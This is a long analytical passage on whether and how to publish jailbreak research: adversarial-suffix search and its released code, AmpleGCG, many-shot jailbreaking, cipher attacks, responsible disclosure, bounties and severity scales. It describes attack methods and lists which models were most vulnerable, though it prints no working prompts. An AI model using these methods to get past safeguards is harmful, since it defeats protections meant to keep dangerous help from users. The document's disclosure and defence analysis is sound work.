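The follow-up study on stories prints an example to illustrate the structure of the attack "without enabling direct reproduction". It removes the harmful technical content but leaves the surrounding story and the instructions to the model, so the example is close to a reusable template, even though the 40 prompts from the experiment are still private. The baking poem in the earlier paper helps an attacker less, because each request needs a new poem, but it does show the form that the withheld poems share.

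Wei and colleagues chose their examples better. The jailbreaks they printed in full worked at the time but were among the weaker ones. They were still enough to explain why safety training fails, which was the paper's purpose. An author can usually illustrate a principle with a weak attack or one that developers have already blocked.

Details that are harmless separately can also help an attacker when they are published together. For each of its four jailbreaks, *ADVERSA* identifies the model, the objective and the general framing. Three of the four succeeded on the first message, so an attacker who knows these details has little left to find except the phrasing. Owiredu-Ashley could have reported the framings and the targets separately and lost very little, because four cases are too few to show that a framing suits a particular model.

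Authors are poor judges of how much a description reveals, because they already know the prompt. They could ask a colleague who hasn't seen it to try to rebuild it from the draft. If the colleague succeeded in an afternoon, the authors would need to redact more or accept that they were publishing the attack.

### Naming the weakest models

Bisconti et al. and Barton-Cooper named every model they tested, whereas MLCommons removed the names from its jailbreak results. Barton-Cooper recognised that naming models puts pressure on developers to improve but also shows attackers which targets are easiest.

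A list of weak models is of limited use to someone who already has a working jailbreak, since they can quickly try the jailbreak on two dozen models. The list is more useful to someone who has only the idea, because a clumsy attempt is more likely to work on a weak model, and an early success shows what to refine.

The list can also help attackers who use a different jailbreak from the one in the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 of the handwritten poems and to more than 95% of Barton-Cooper's requests. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 10% and 0%. The two attacks have little in common, so these results probably reflect the general quality of each model's safeguards.

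Results broken down by both model and subject reveal even more. Without reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fully harmful answers to 34% of all Barton-Cooper's requests, but to 26 of the 29 about hacking. From this, its developer can learn where the safeguards are weakest and an attacker can learn what to ask. A paper could publish each model's overall score and send the breakdown by subject only to the developer.

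Naming a vulnerable model helps attackers less as its developer repairs it. Barton-Cooper found Grok 4 among the easiest models to jailbreak in the autumn of 2025, but in his later tests it gave a fully harmful answer to only 11% of the requests. Waiting to name a model can therefore remove much of the danger if the model runs on its developer's own servers. Waiting doesn't have this benefit for an open-weight model. The case for naming such a model is stronger than the case for waiting, because its users have no other way to learn that it is weak and may be able to add their own filters.

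## Releasing or withholding attack code: the adversarial suffix case

Attack code can generate any number of prompts, each a separate attack. Barton-Cooper dropped his plan to release his code once he saw what it could do, but other researchers who automate jailbreaks have often released theirs. The best-known case is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023), which showed that a program could write jailbreaks that worked on leading commercial chatbots. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published the program.

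### How a suffix search works

The search starts with a harmful request followed by meaningless placeholder text. The program changes this text piece by piece until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. Zou and colleagues relied on the fact that a model that begins this way usually goes on to give the forbidden answer. The program tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log p(agreement | request + suffix)

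Here p is the probability that the model begins its answer with a set phrase of agreement. In each round, the program uses the model's parameters to estimate which small changes to the suffix would lower the loss, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. After several hundred rounds, the suffix usually looks like gibberish, though a few suffixes contain phrases a person can understand.

The method needs the model's parameters, so it runs only on open-weight models. To attack other models, the team searched for suffixes that worked on 25 requests and up to four open-weight models at once, then added them to prompts for commercial models. The table gives the success rates on 388 requests not used in the search.

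| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, and its introduction gives slightly different ones. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success, so some of the successes may have been useless answers. They suspected that the GPT models were unusually easy targets because Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

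A developer can block a known suffix by checking incoming prompts for its text, but running the search again from a different random starting point produces a new suffix. The code also works on models created after it was written. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Kolter (2023), a co-author of the work, said in his talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that the team ran the search on Llama Guard later that day and found a string that made it label a request for bomb instructions as safe.

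### What the team released and what it held back

The team released its search code and AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests it had used. To limit harm, the paper prints only fragments of two suffixes. But the project's website showed some complete suffixes in worked examples, and The New York Times printed another. The newspaper reported that the researchers held back other suffixes to prevent widespread misuse (Metz, 2023).

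Zou and colleagues explained on the website that they had chosen examples in which the request was vague or the answer relatively harmless. This made the answers safer to publish, but not the suffixes, because a universal suffix also works on more harmful requests. In a blog post titled *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the software developer Simon Willison reported that one of the strings worked when he tried it on ChatGPT.

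Withholding the remaining suffixes could only hinder people who wanted something to paste in and couldn't run the code, since anyone with the skill and a suitable processor could make more. The team had therefore withheld the suffixes, which developers could most easily block, and released the code, which they could not. This makes sense if the aim is to stop casual misuse while giving researchers a tool, but the suffixes that appeared in the press undid much of the protection against casual misuse.

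The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. Metz wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic learned of the methods earlier that week, and Kolter said the companies heard "a little bit beforehand". A few days may be enough time to block specific strings, but not to retrain a model.

### Would a dedicated team have found it anyway?

Zou and colleagues thought they should disclose the research "in full". They argued that the techniques were easy to implement, had appeared in similar forms before, and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team" that wanted harmful content. People were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks widely, they said, so releasing the research would do little extra harm for the time being. They expected the risk to grow as people gave language models the power to act, and they wanted to make this danger clear.

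Their experiments give the argument some support. They compared their search with AutoPrompt, a closely related method from 2020. On Vicuna, both methods produced a suffix that succeeded on 98% of the requests held back for testing, so an attacker with the older method could already have broken a weak model. On Llama-2, which was harder to attack, AutoPrompt's suffix succeeded on 35% and theirs on 84%.

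But earlier in 2023, a group led by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini had tried and failed to produce reliable attacks on language models by automatic search. The December 2023 revision of the Zou paper lists Carlini as an author. Zou and colleagues asked why such a simple attack did not already exist, and guessed that earlier researchers had been working on easier problems, such as fooling programs that classify text. This history suggests that someone would have found the method eventually, though not necessarily soon. Even a year's delay could matter if developers used it to improve their safeguards.

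The argument also concerns only dedicated teams, while publishing attack code helps the larger group of people who can run it but would not have invented it. In 2023, though, they had little to gain. Kolter demonstrated the attack by asking how to hotwire a car, and said he had no idea whether the answer was right. He thought a chatbot's forbidden answers were not yet a serious problem, and worried more about systems that use language models to process text from strangers.

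The case for releasing the code was therefore strong in 2023, but it depended on the models' limited abilities. An author who makes the same argument for releasing a new attack's code today has to show that the harm is still small.

### The blocked strings and the new ones

WIRED reported in August 2023 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each blocked the strings published in the paper but had not found a general defence. Kolter then sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot, and said, "We have thousands of these."

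By December, Kolter believed the companies had only filtered out the exact string published in the press, perhaps because so many people were trying it. In a live demonstration on GPT-3.5, a different suffix worked on the first attempt, although he had warned the audience that it worked only about half the time.

ChatGPT had resisted the attacks for a while that autumn. It would begin to answer, then stop and withdraw what it had written. Kolter thought that OpenAI had added a filter and then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, though he could not confirm this. If he was right, OpenAI had a broader defence but chose not to keep it. Such filters seem to have become less disruptive since then, as those that Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026 rarely flagged real traffic.

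Developers can sometimes block the search for adversarial suffixes as well as the suffixes it finds. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) mentions two methods from 2024 that found suffixes for OpenAI's models without access to their parameters. Both relied on a setting in OpenAI's API that no longer behaves as they required, so neither works on those models now. This kind of fix is possible only when the attack has to query a model on the developer's servers. It can't stop an attacker from running the search on a downloaded model and using the resulting suffix against another model.

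### A generator that its authors planned to withhold

Liao and Sun (2024) soon improved the search in *AmpleGCG*. The original program kept only the suffix with the lowest loss, so it discarded many others that worked. They saved all the candidates and tried each one, which raised the success rate from 20% to 77% on 30 requests to a small Llama-2 model. For each request that succeeded, they found more than 12,000 working suffixes on average, too many for a developer to find and block one at a time.

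They then trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on the successful suffixes so that it could write new ones directly. AmpleGCG took about four seconds to produce 200 suffixes for a request, while the original search took six hours to find a universal suffix for the same Llama-2 model. At least one of the 200 worked on 99 of 100 test requests, although on average only about 11 of the 200 worked per request.

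The improvement came partly from the number of attempts. Liao and Sun tested 50 requests on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023 and counted a request as a success if any suffix worked. On GPT-3.5, one suffix from the original search succeeded on 6% of requests, 140 saved suffixes on 28%, and 400 suffixes from AmpleGCG on 80%. The figures for GPT-4 were 0%, 2% and 12%. AmpleGCG reached 99% on a newer version of GPT-3.5, so updating the model had not stopped the attack.

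Liao and Sun planned to release the code for their improved search, which they thought would add little risk because the original search was already public. They planned to withhold the AmpleGCG model because they feared it would let malicious users attack other models quickly. They would share its suffixes, and possibly the model, with verified organisations on request. However, their paper links to a version of the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so either the plan changed or people need approval to download it there.

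Separating the code from the trained model is reasonable, because the model saves the user most of the time and computing. But the protection is temporary, since the paper explains how to train a similar model. At the speeds Liao and Sun reported, searching for suffixes against Llama-2 for all 445 of their initial requests would take one data-centre processor about three weeks. An attacker with a modest budget could rent twenty processors and finish in little more than a day, so withholding the model would mainly stop people unwilling to wait or to rent more processors.

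Judging each release only by the risk it adds can miss the combined effect of several releases. Zou and colleagues justified releasing their code by citing similar methods in earlier papers, and Liao and Sun then justified their own release by citing the code from Zou and colleagues. Each step may add little risk, but together they took the field in less than a year from unreliable automatic attacks to generating 200 suffixes in four seconds. Authors who consider only the risk added by their own release will nearly always decide to publish.

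*AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) reported higher success rates with fewer attempts. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2025) made the search faster, reported success rates near 100% and released its code. Wang and colleagues also released the code for *AttnGCG* (2025), a version of the attack that raised success rates by an average of about 7% on Llama-2 models and 10% on Google's open-weight Gemma models.

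Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a simplified package that runs the original search with a few lines of code. It said this made the attack "more accessible than ever" and invited people to test their own systems with it. Improving such attacks may no longer require human researchers. According to the title of a 2026 paper by Panfilov and colleagues, listed in the essayist Gwern's *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, automated research has discovered state-of-the-art attack algorithms.

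### Releasing the prompts and logs as well

Andriushchenko and colleagues went further than Zou and colleagues by releasing their code, logs and jailbreak strings so that others could reproduce the results. They used the file format of JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues' open collection, and printed their main template in full. Their attack combined a handwritten template with an automated search for a suffix, adapted to each model. According to a GPT-4 judge, it succeeded on all 50 test requests for every leading model they tried, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

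Their results show how much the template and the search each contributed. On GPT-3.5, the template alone succeeded on every request, so a reader could have copied it from the paper without needing any code. On the smallest Llama-2 model, the template alone never succeeded, but adding the search raised the success rate to 50%, and a refined version of the search raised it to 100%. Withholding the template would have protected GPT-3.5 from casual users, while Llama-2 would have benefited more from withholding the code.

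R2D2 is the clearest example of the benefits of publishing code. Its developers had trained this open-weight model to resist the suffix search from Zou and colleagues. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it was especially sensitive to another kind of prompt, and their attack succeeded on 100% of requests. The best earlier attack had succeeded on 61%, though on a different set of requests. Testing with a fixed list of old suffixes would probably have missed this weakness. Safeguard testers need attacks they can adapt to each defence, and working code makes this much easier.

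The released logs are also useful because anyone can use them to check GPT-4's scoring. The authors read the answers from Claude 2.1 and found that GPT-4 had wrongly counted about 20% of them as successes. But they didn't need to print a template that worked on every request to GPT-3.5 in order to release the logs and code. They could have shared it with researchers who asked and still published the search, though some results would have taken longer to reproduce.

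Guo, Li and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Involuntary Jailbreak*, printed a complete handwritten prompt that made models write forbidden questions and answer them. They had no general fix. They sent the prompt to the developers before publication and promised to release their code. For most of the models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, more than 90 of 100 attempts produced at least one unsafe answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted, though they also refused many harmless questions.

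The paper masks details in the harmful answers with asterisks, but a reader could have used the printed prompt to generate similar, unmasked answers. Withholding the code would not have prevented this either, because the prompt was the whole attack and the code could only have made it easier to send and score many attempts.

Guo and colleagues thought the immediate risk was limited because some answers lacked specific detail and developers could easily block this particular prompt. They admitted that a user might be able to get more detail, and they thought blocking the prompt's countless variants would be far harder. If they were right, waiting for a complete fix could have meant never publishing. But they could have published the finding and withheld the prompt until developers had blocked at least its exact wording.

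### Suffixes and current safeguards

The suffixes of 2023 are probably useless against today's best-defended models. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested 1,500 jailbreaks for FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembling them mostly from publicly known techniques. They rewrote the prompts they found because they expected developers to have patched the exact versions of widely circulated attacks, though the underlying technique might still work in a new form.

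They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. When they combined techniques at random, they found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an expert chose the combinations, they found 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini.

But Timm and colleagues left out suffix search and every other method that repeatedly adjusts an attack in response to its target, because running them on so many cases would have taken too many resources. They noted that such methods can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards, where fixed prompts stop yielding gains. The good results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore do not show that a new suffix would fail against them.

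There are reasons to expect that it usually would. Suffixes transferred poorly to Claude 2 in 2023, and to GPT-4 even with hundreds of attempts per request. A user who sends hundreds of strings of gibberish is also easy to notice, and OpenAI told WIRED in 2023 that it was working on ways to identify unusual patterns of activity. However, Liao and Sun disguised their suffixes from a filter that looks for improbable text, and the disguised suffixes succeeded on 80% of requests. That filter was simple, and an attacker today may also have to get past filters that check the model's answer.

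Attackers have cheaper options than suffix search for models with weaker safeguards. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by trying random combinations cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, as the makers of Dolphin did, and then needs no jailbreak. Publishing another suffix search therefore adds little danger for these models. It could add more for a well-defended commercial model if the new suffixes transferred to it, so authors should test for transfer before releasing the code.

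## Telling developers before publication, and what counts as a fix

Someone who finds that an attack works on a commercial model can warn the developer before publishing it. Zou and colleagues gave developers a few days' notice, while other authors have waited months. The warning helps only if it reaches people who can act on it and they have some way to repair the model, and in 2026 researchers could not count on either.

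### From discovery to publication

Researchers first need to know which models a jailbreak works on, because this determines whom they should tell. If it works on several companies' models, any company they leave out will learn of the attack only at publication, when attackers do too. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

They then send the evidence. A developer needs the exact prompt, the model's version and settings, and some of the completions, which is the material the authors plan to keep from everyone else. A summary won't let an engineer reproduce the problem. In HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic invites anyone who finds a safety problem to email it "with sufficient details for us to replicate the issue". (HackerOne runs bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, on behalf of other companies.)

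If an embargo covers several developers, the slowest can delay publication unless the authors set a date in advance. When the embargo ends, a developer may have fixed the model, decided not to, or never replied. The authors can check for a fix by running the prompt again, but if it no longer works, the developer may have blocked only that prompt. Trying several reworded versions is a better test.

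Finally, the authors decide what to publish. If the weakness still has no complete fix, they have to choose between describing it and keeping quiet.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anthropic faced this choice with an attack its own researchers had investigated. It announced the attack in April 2024 in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024), and Anil, Durmus and colleagues gave the technical details in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). The attacker fills a prompt with many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question, and the model continues the pattern.

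Prompts with five such examples failed against Claude 2.0, but prompts with 256 worked consistently. The attack became practical because developers had enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and a million or more in some models a year later. Anil and colleagues also jailbroke GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They counted successes with a program that detected refusals, so some of those successes may have been empty jailbreaks.

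Anthropic shared the details in confidence with researchers at universities and competing companies before publishing. In the version of the paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Anil and colleagues add that they held a disclosure meeting with some of the largest providers before submitting it, to give them time to prepare. Anthropic did not name the companies or give the length of the embargo in its announcement, so it's hard to judge how much they could have done before publication.

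The paper describes the attack fully enough for a reader to rebuild it, and its appendix prints sample harmful questions and the prompt the team used to generate more. The team withheld its code and data, but the reason it gave on the conference's checklist was that they were proprietary, not that they were dangerous. Withholding them probably protected few people because, as Anil and colleagues pointed out, attackers could write the examples by hand or generate them with a public model that doesn't refuse.

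Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing before it had a complete solution:

- The attack had proved hard to stop, and the company wanted more researchers working on it.
- It had already told many people in confidence, and it wanted developers to get used to sharing such attacks openly.
- The attack was simple and researchers had already studied short versions, so someone else would probably find it soon.
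- The models of the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, so it was better to deal with jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived.

The most convincing of these reasons is the simplicity of the attack, because no redacted description could have been both informative and safe. The confidential briefings are a weaker reason, since developers can share attacks privately. The argument about limited harm no longer holds, because Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

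### What the defences achieved

Anil and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger in a predictable way as they added examples. They measured a model's resistance as the average of −log p, where p is the probability that it gives a particular harmful answer. For a prompt with n examples:

resistance = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the resistance when there are few examples, α sets how fast more examples reduce it, and K is the floor it never falls below. A lasting defence would have to bring α close to zero or raise K.

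Training did neither. Ordinary safety training raised C but left α roughly unchanged, and so did training on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples. If K is zero and α is 0.5, doubling C means an attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same result. That may be enough to protect a model that can't read such a long prompt. But the protection shrinks when a developer enlarges the context window, or when an attacker combines the examples with another jailbreak and so needs fewer of them.

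The team had more success changing the prompt before the model read it. With 205 examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on questions about deception. Adding sample refusals to the prompt reduced this only to 54%, while adding a warning before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. In its announcement, Anthropic cites the drop from 61% to 2% as its main evidence of progress.

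This is a large effect, but it comes from one category of question, and the team had not tested whether the warning made the model less useful for ordinary work. Anthropic also said in the announcement that it had put some defences in place, but did not say whether this was one of them. The 2% figure is a promising experimental result, but it does not measure how well Claude resisted the attack in April 2024.

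A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got better results with training in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Panickssery had also co-written the original paper. They trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks that ended in a proper response. They also removed from the user's text the markers that indicate who is speaking. Each measure helped, and together they nearly eliminated successful attacks with up to 48 examples in the prompt. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

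Unlike Anil and colleagues, they found that training greatly reduced the benefit of adding more examples. This may be partly because they trained on much longer attacks, with up to 65 examples instead of ten. But they tested only prompts of up to 8,192 tokens, which they gave as the model's limit. For one set of questions, they estimated that the attack would start to work on the trained model at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Many models could already read prompts that long in 2024, so this training might also only delay the attack.

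*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that long prompts could defeat the refusals of well-trained models even without a varied collection of harmful examples. A defence that recognises only the pattern in Anthropic's paper could miss such prompts.

Publishing therefore achieved some of what Anthropic had hoped for. It gave other researchers a measurement to repeat and a result to improve on, though one of the original authors helped produce the best-tested improvement.

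### What a fix can change

A company that says it has fixed a jailbreak may have done no more than block a specific string, as companies did with the published suffixes in 2023. New strings still get through, but blocking is worth doing if a prompt has appeared in the press, because most people who try it will paste it in unchanged.

Training a model against a pattern covers more, since the model may also learn to refuse versions it hasn't seen. But in the many-shot experiments, training on short attacks left the model open to longer ones, and a developer who tested only short prompts would have thought the problem solved. Retraining also takes longer and can change how the model behaves elsewhere, so the developer has to test it again.

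Adding a filter can be quicker than changing the model. In June 2026, Anthropic built one in about three weeks to stop a reported technique for bypassing Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The filter blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A different technique might still get past it.

Developers can rarely remove the weakness itself without losing something useful. Many-shot jailbreaking relies on a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which people also use to show it how they want a task done. Anthropic noted that a shorter context window would stop the attack entirely, but rejected this because users would lose the benefit of long inputs. A developer can remove a weakness with little loss only when it depends on a feature that few customers need. This seems to have been true of the API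 setting that two suffix searches relied on, which OpenAI changed.

None of these measures affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anil and colleagues could brief Meta and Mistral about their models, but an embargo could protect only future releases and services that the companies ran themselves.

A paper that reports a fix should say what the developer changed and whether the authors tested the fix with reworded prompts. "The vendor has patched the issue" could mean that the developer blocked a string or retrained the model, and a reader needs to know which to decide whether the prompt is safe to publish.

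### Where to send a report

Anthropic could brief its competitors because it knew whom to contact, but independent researchers often don't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

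Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on feedback tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but can't explain the method that produced it. A lasting fix may take years, but Google could use a report to add a filter in the meantime if its staff could see the jailbreak as well as the answer.

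SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may still have acted on the report or found the problem independently, since Grok 4 resisted his template much better in later tests. But he could not tell whether a fix was coming, so he had no basis for choosing an embargo.

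Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports partly because they fear lawsuits. A written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone who later sues it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that this fear explains SpaceXAI's silence, and having too few staff to read reports would produce the same result.

Researchers also take a legal risk, because trying to get harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies, and the promises not to sue that protect people who report software flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release, yet he and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable for repairs.

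### Confidentiality without an end date

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. The April 2026 terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the agreement. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got answers to all five of its biology questions. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000.

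According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's programme also forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. Unlike an embargo, this restriction has no end date. If an attack also works on other companies' models, the agreements don't clearly allow a participant to warn those companies.

Rewards can also leave gaps in what people report. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier bounty for universal jailbreaks of filters that the company had not yet deployed. That is a good time to find a weakness, but the bounty gives people no obvious place to report a jailbreak of a product already in use. OpenAI's biology programme would not cover the universal jailbreak that, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

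Anthropic is more open about ordinary security flaws. In its general vulnerability policy on HackerOne, it asks researchers to wait for written notice before disclosing a flaw, but it supports their right to publish it and leaves them free to report similar flaws elsewhere.

The company also sets deadlines when it finds flaws in others' software. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the usual deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the new deadlines start in 2027 and that Anthropic shortened them because AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* allows longer delays for compelling security reasons, but it does not generally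 apply to outsiders' reports about Anthropic.

So Anthropic may give a software vendor 30 days, while a researcher who gives Anthropic a weapons jailbreak may have to stay silent indefinitely. Some difference is reasonable, because jailbreaks are harder to fix than faulty code. That difficulty is a good reason to keep the prompt and the completions secret, but once the company has resolved the jailbreak, it doesn't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed.

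Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers before then. This would do little harm to the companies' security, though it might embarrass them.

### A more open channel and a severity scale

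Anthropic accepted similar terms in mid-2026, when it opened a programme only for jailbreaks that get help with hacking from Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of pressure from the US government, not because hacking is more dangerous than biological weapons. It may also be easier to be open about hacking because defenders can often use the same information to repair their systems.

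Companies usually decide for themselves how serious a report is, often by rules they don't publish. They have a reason to give low grades, because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation and may entitle the finder to a reward. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has drafted a public scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and adds up scores for:

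- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level, whatever its other scores. The total score sets a minimum level. The assessor can raise that level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

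A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 on the last criterion, discoverability, while a public one gets full marks. Publication does increase the danger, but if a company repairs the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, a researcher who keeps an attack confidential may wait longer for a fix than one who posts the prompt online. A company could avoid this by basing its deadline for a fix on how severe the jailbreak would be if it leaked.

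A jailbreak's severity can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. This would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. Authors could use the same reasoning to decide when to release an old prompt, provided the prompt doesn't work on newer, more capable models.

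### One place to report

Even with a shared scale, a researcher would still have to send the same report to several companies. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a first step, because it works only if the companies choose to take part.

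They want an independent clearinghouse to go further. It would check the identity of people submitting jailbreaks, grade each jailbreak by a common standard with help from specialists, and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund supported by the companies, and release statistics on how quickly each model was fixed. The companies have already agreed to exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but outsiders can't see how much they use the agreement.

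A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports would solve many of the problems that independent researchers face. It would also hold many working jailbreaks, some not yet fixed, which would make it a valuable target for thieves. CERT/CC has handled unpublished software flaws for decades, so the risk is familiar, but a stolen universal jailbreak could be easier to use than most stolen exploits. The clearinghouse would also need authority or public pressure behind it, because companies that ignore researchers' emails could ignore its emails too.

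### Three reports about one attack

The companies' handling of a single attack shows how uneven the channels are. Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University found that several models would answer harmful requests written in a cipher. In his September 2026 paper, Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, recorded how he had reported it:

| Company | How he reported it | What happened |
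|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Emails to its user-safety address in April and on 20 May, then messages to individual researchers | No useful reply to the emails; one researcher answered and promised to pass on a detailed report |
| OpenAI | A content-report form on 20 May | Replies within days; support staff thanked him and passed the findings to the responsible teams |
| Google | The reporting tool in Gemini, twice on 20 May, with screenshots | No reply |

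This is one person's experience, but it supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that researchers often need personal contacts. It also shows that an ordinary web form can work if someone reads the submissions. Rivasseau was not part of a bounty program, but OpenAI still asked for enough detail to investigate.

The models then changed, though Rivasseau could not tell why. By 5 June, Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter and less detailed harmful answers. He had told Anthropic that the easiest way to stop the current form of the attack was to remove one option from its API, and Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the company's first model without that option. He would like to believe that his report contributed, but acknowledged that the industry was already moving in this direction.

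A reply from Anthropic or Google would have helped him judge how safe it was to publish. If a company happens to stop an attack while changing a model for another reason, it may bring the weakness back in a later update without noticing. If it made the change because of the report, it can add the attack to the tests it runs before each release.

Rivasseau delayed his paper to give the companies time and withheld his code, which he thought would be safe to publish "once it is useless". But the paper explains the attack step by step and outlines the program, so a competent programmer could probably recreate it. Like Anthropic in 2024, he relied mainly on the early warning for protection. That protection was uncertain for Google, which may never have read his reports.

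### When a private finding reaches the government

A government, as well as the developer, may act on a report. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected security organisations. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. They shared the finding privately, and the US government learned of it. On 12 June it placed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

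Experts disagreed about whether the finding was serious, or even a jailbreak. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including one from a competitor and an open-weight Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities. In its tests, every model could also reproduce the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, argued that nobody had bypassed any safeguard and that defenders need models to find and fix flaws, according to *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*. She and more than 100 other security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions.

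Anthropic had an interest in finding the problem minor, but it was right to make the comparison with other models, because an attacker gains little from jailbreaking one model to get what another provides without a jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day with the new filter in place. Users lost the model for almost three weeks and then had to put up with more false alarms, because of a technique that seems to have added little to what attackers could already do.

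The severity scale was partly a response to this episode. The Amazon finding would probably rank at or near the bottom of it, though the company that drafted the scale had itself been harmed by the lack of one. The case complicates the proposal that researchers should be free to tell governments about jailbreaks. Officials need to know about serious ones, but if they receive a report without an independent assessment, they may act on the fact that a jailbreak exists rather than on what it can do.

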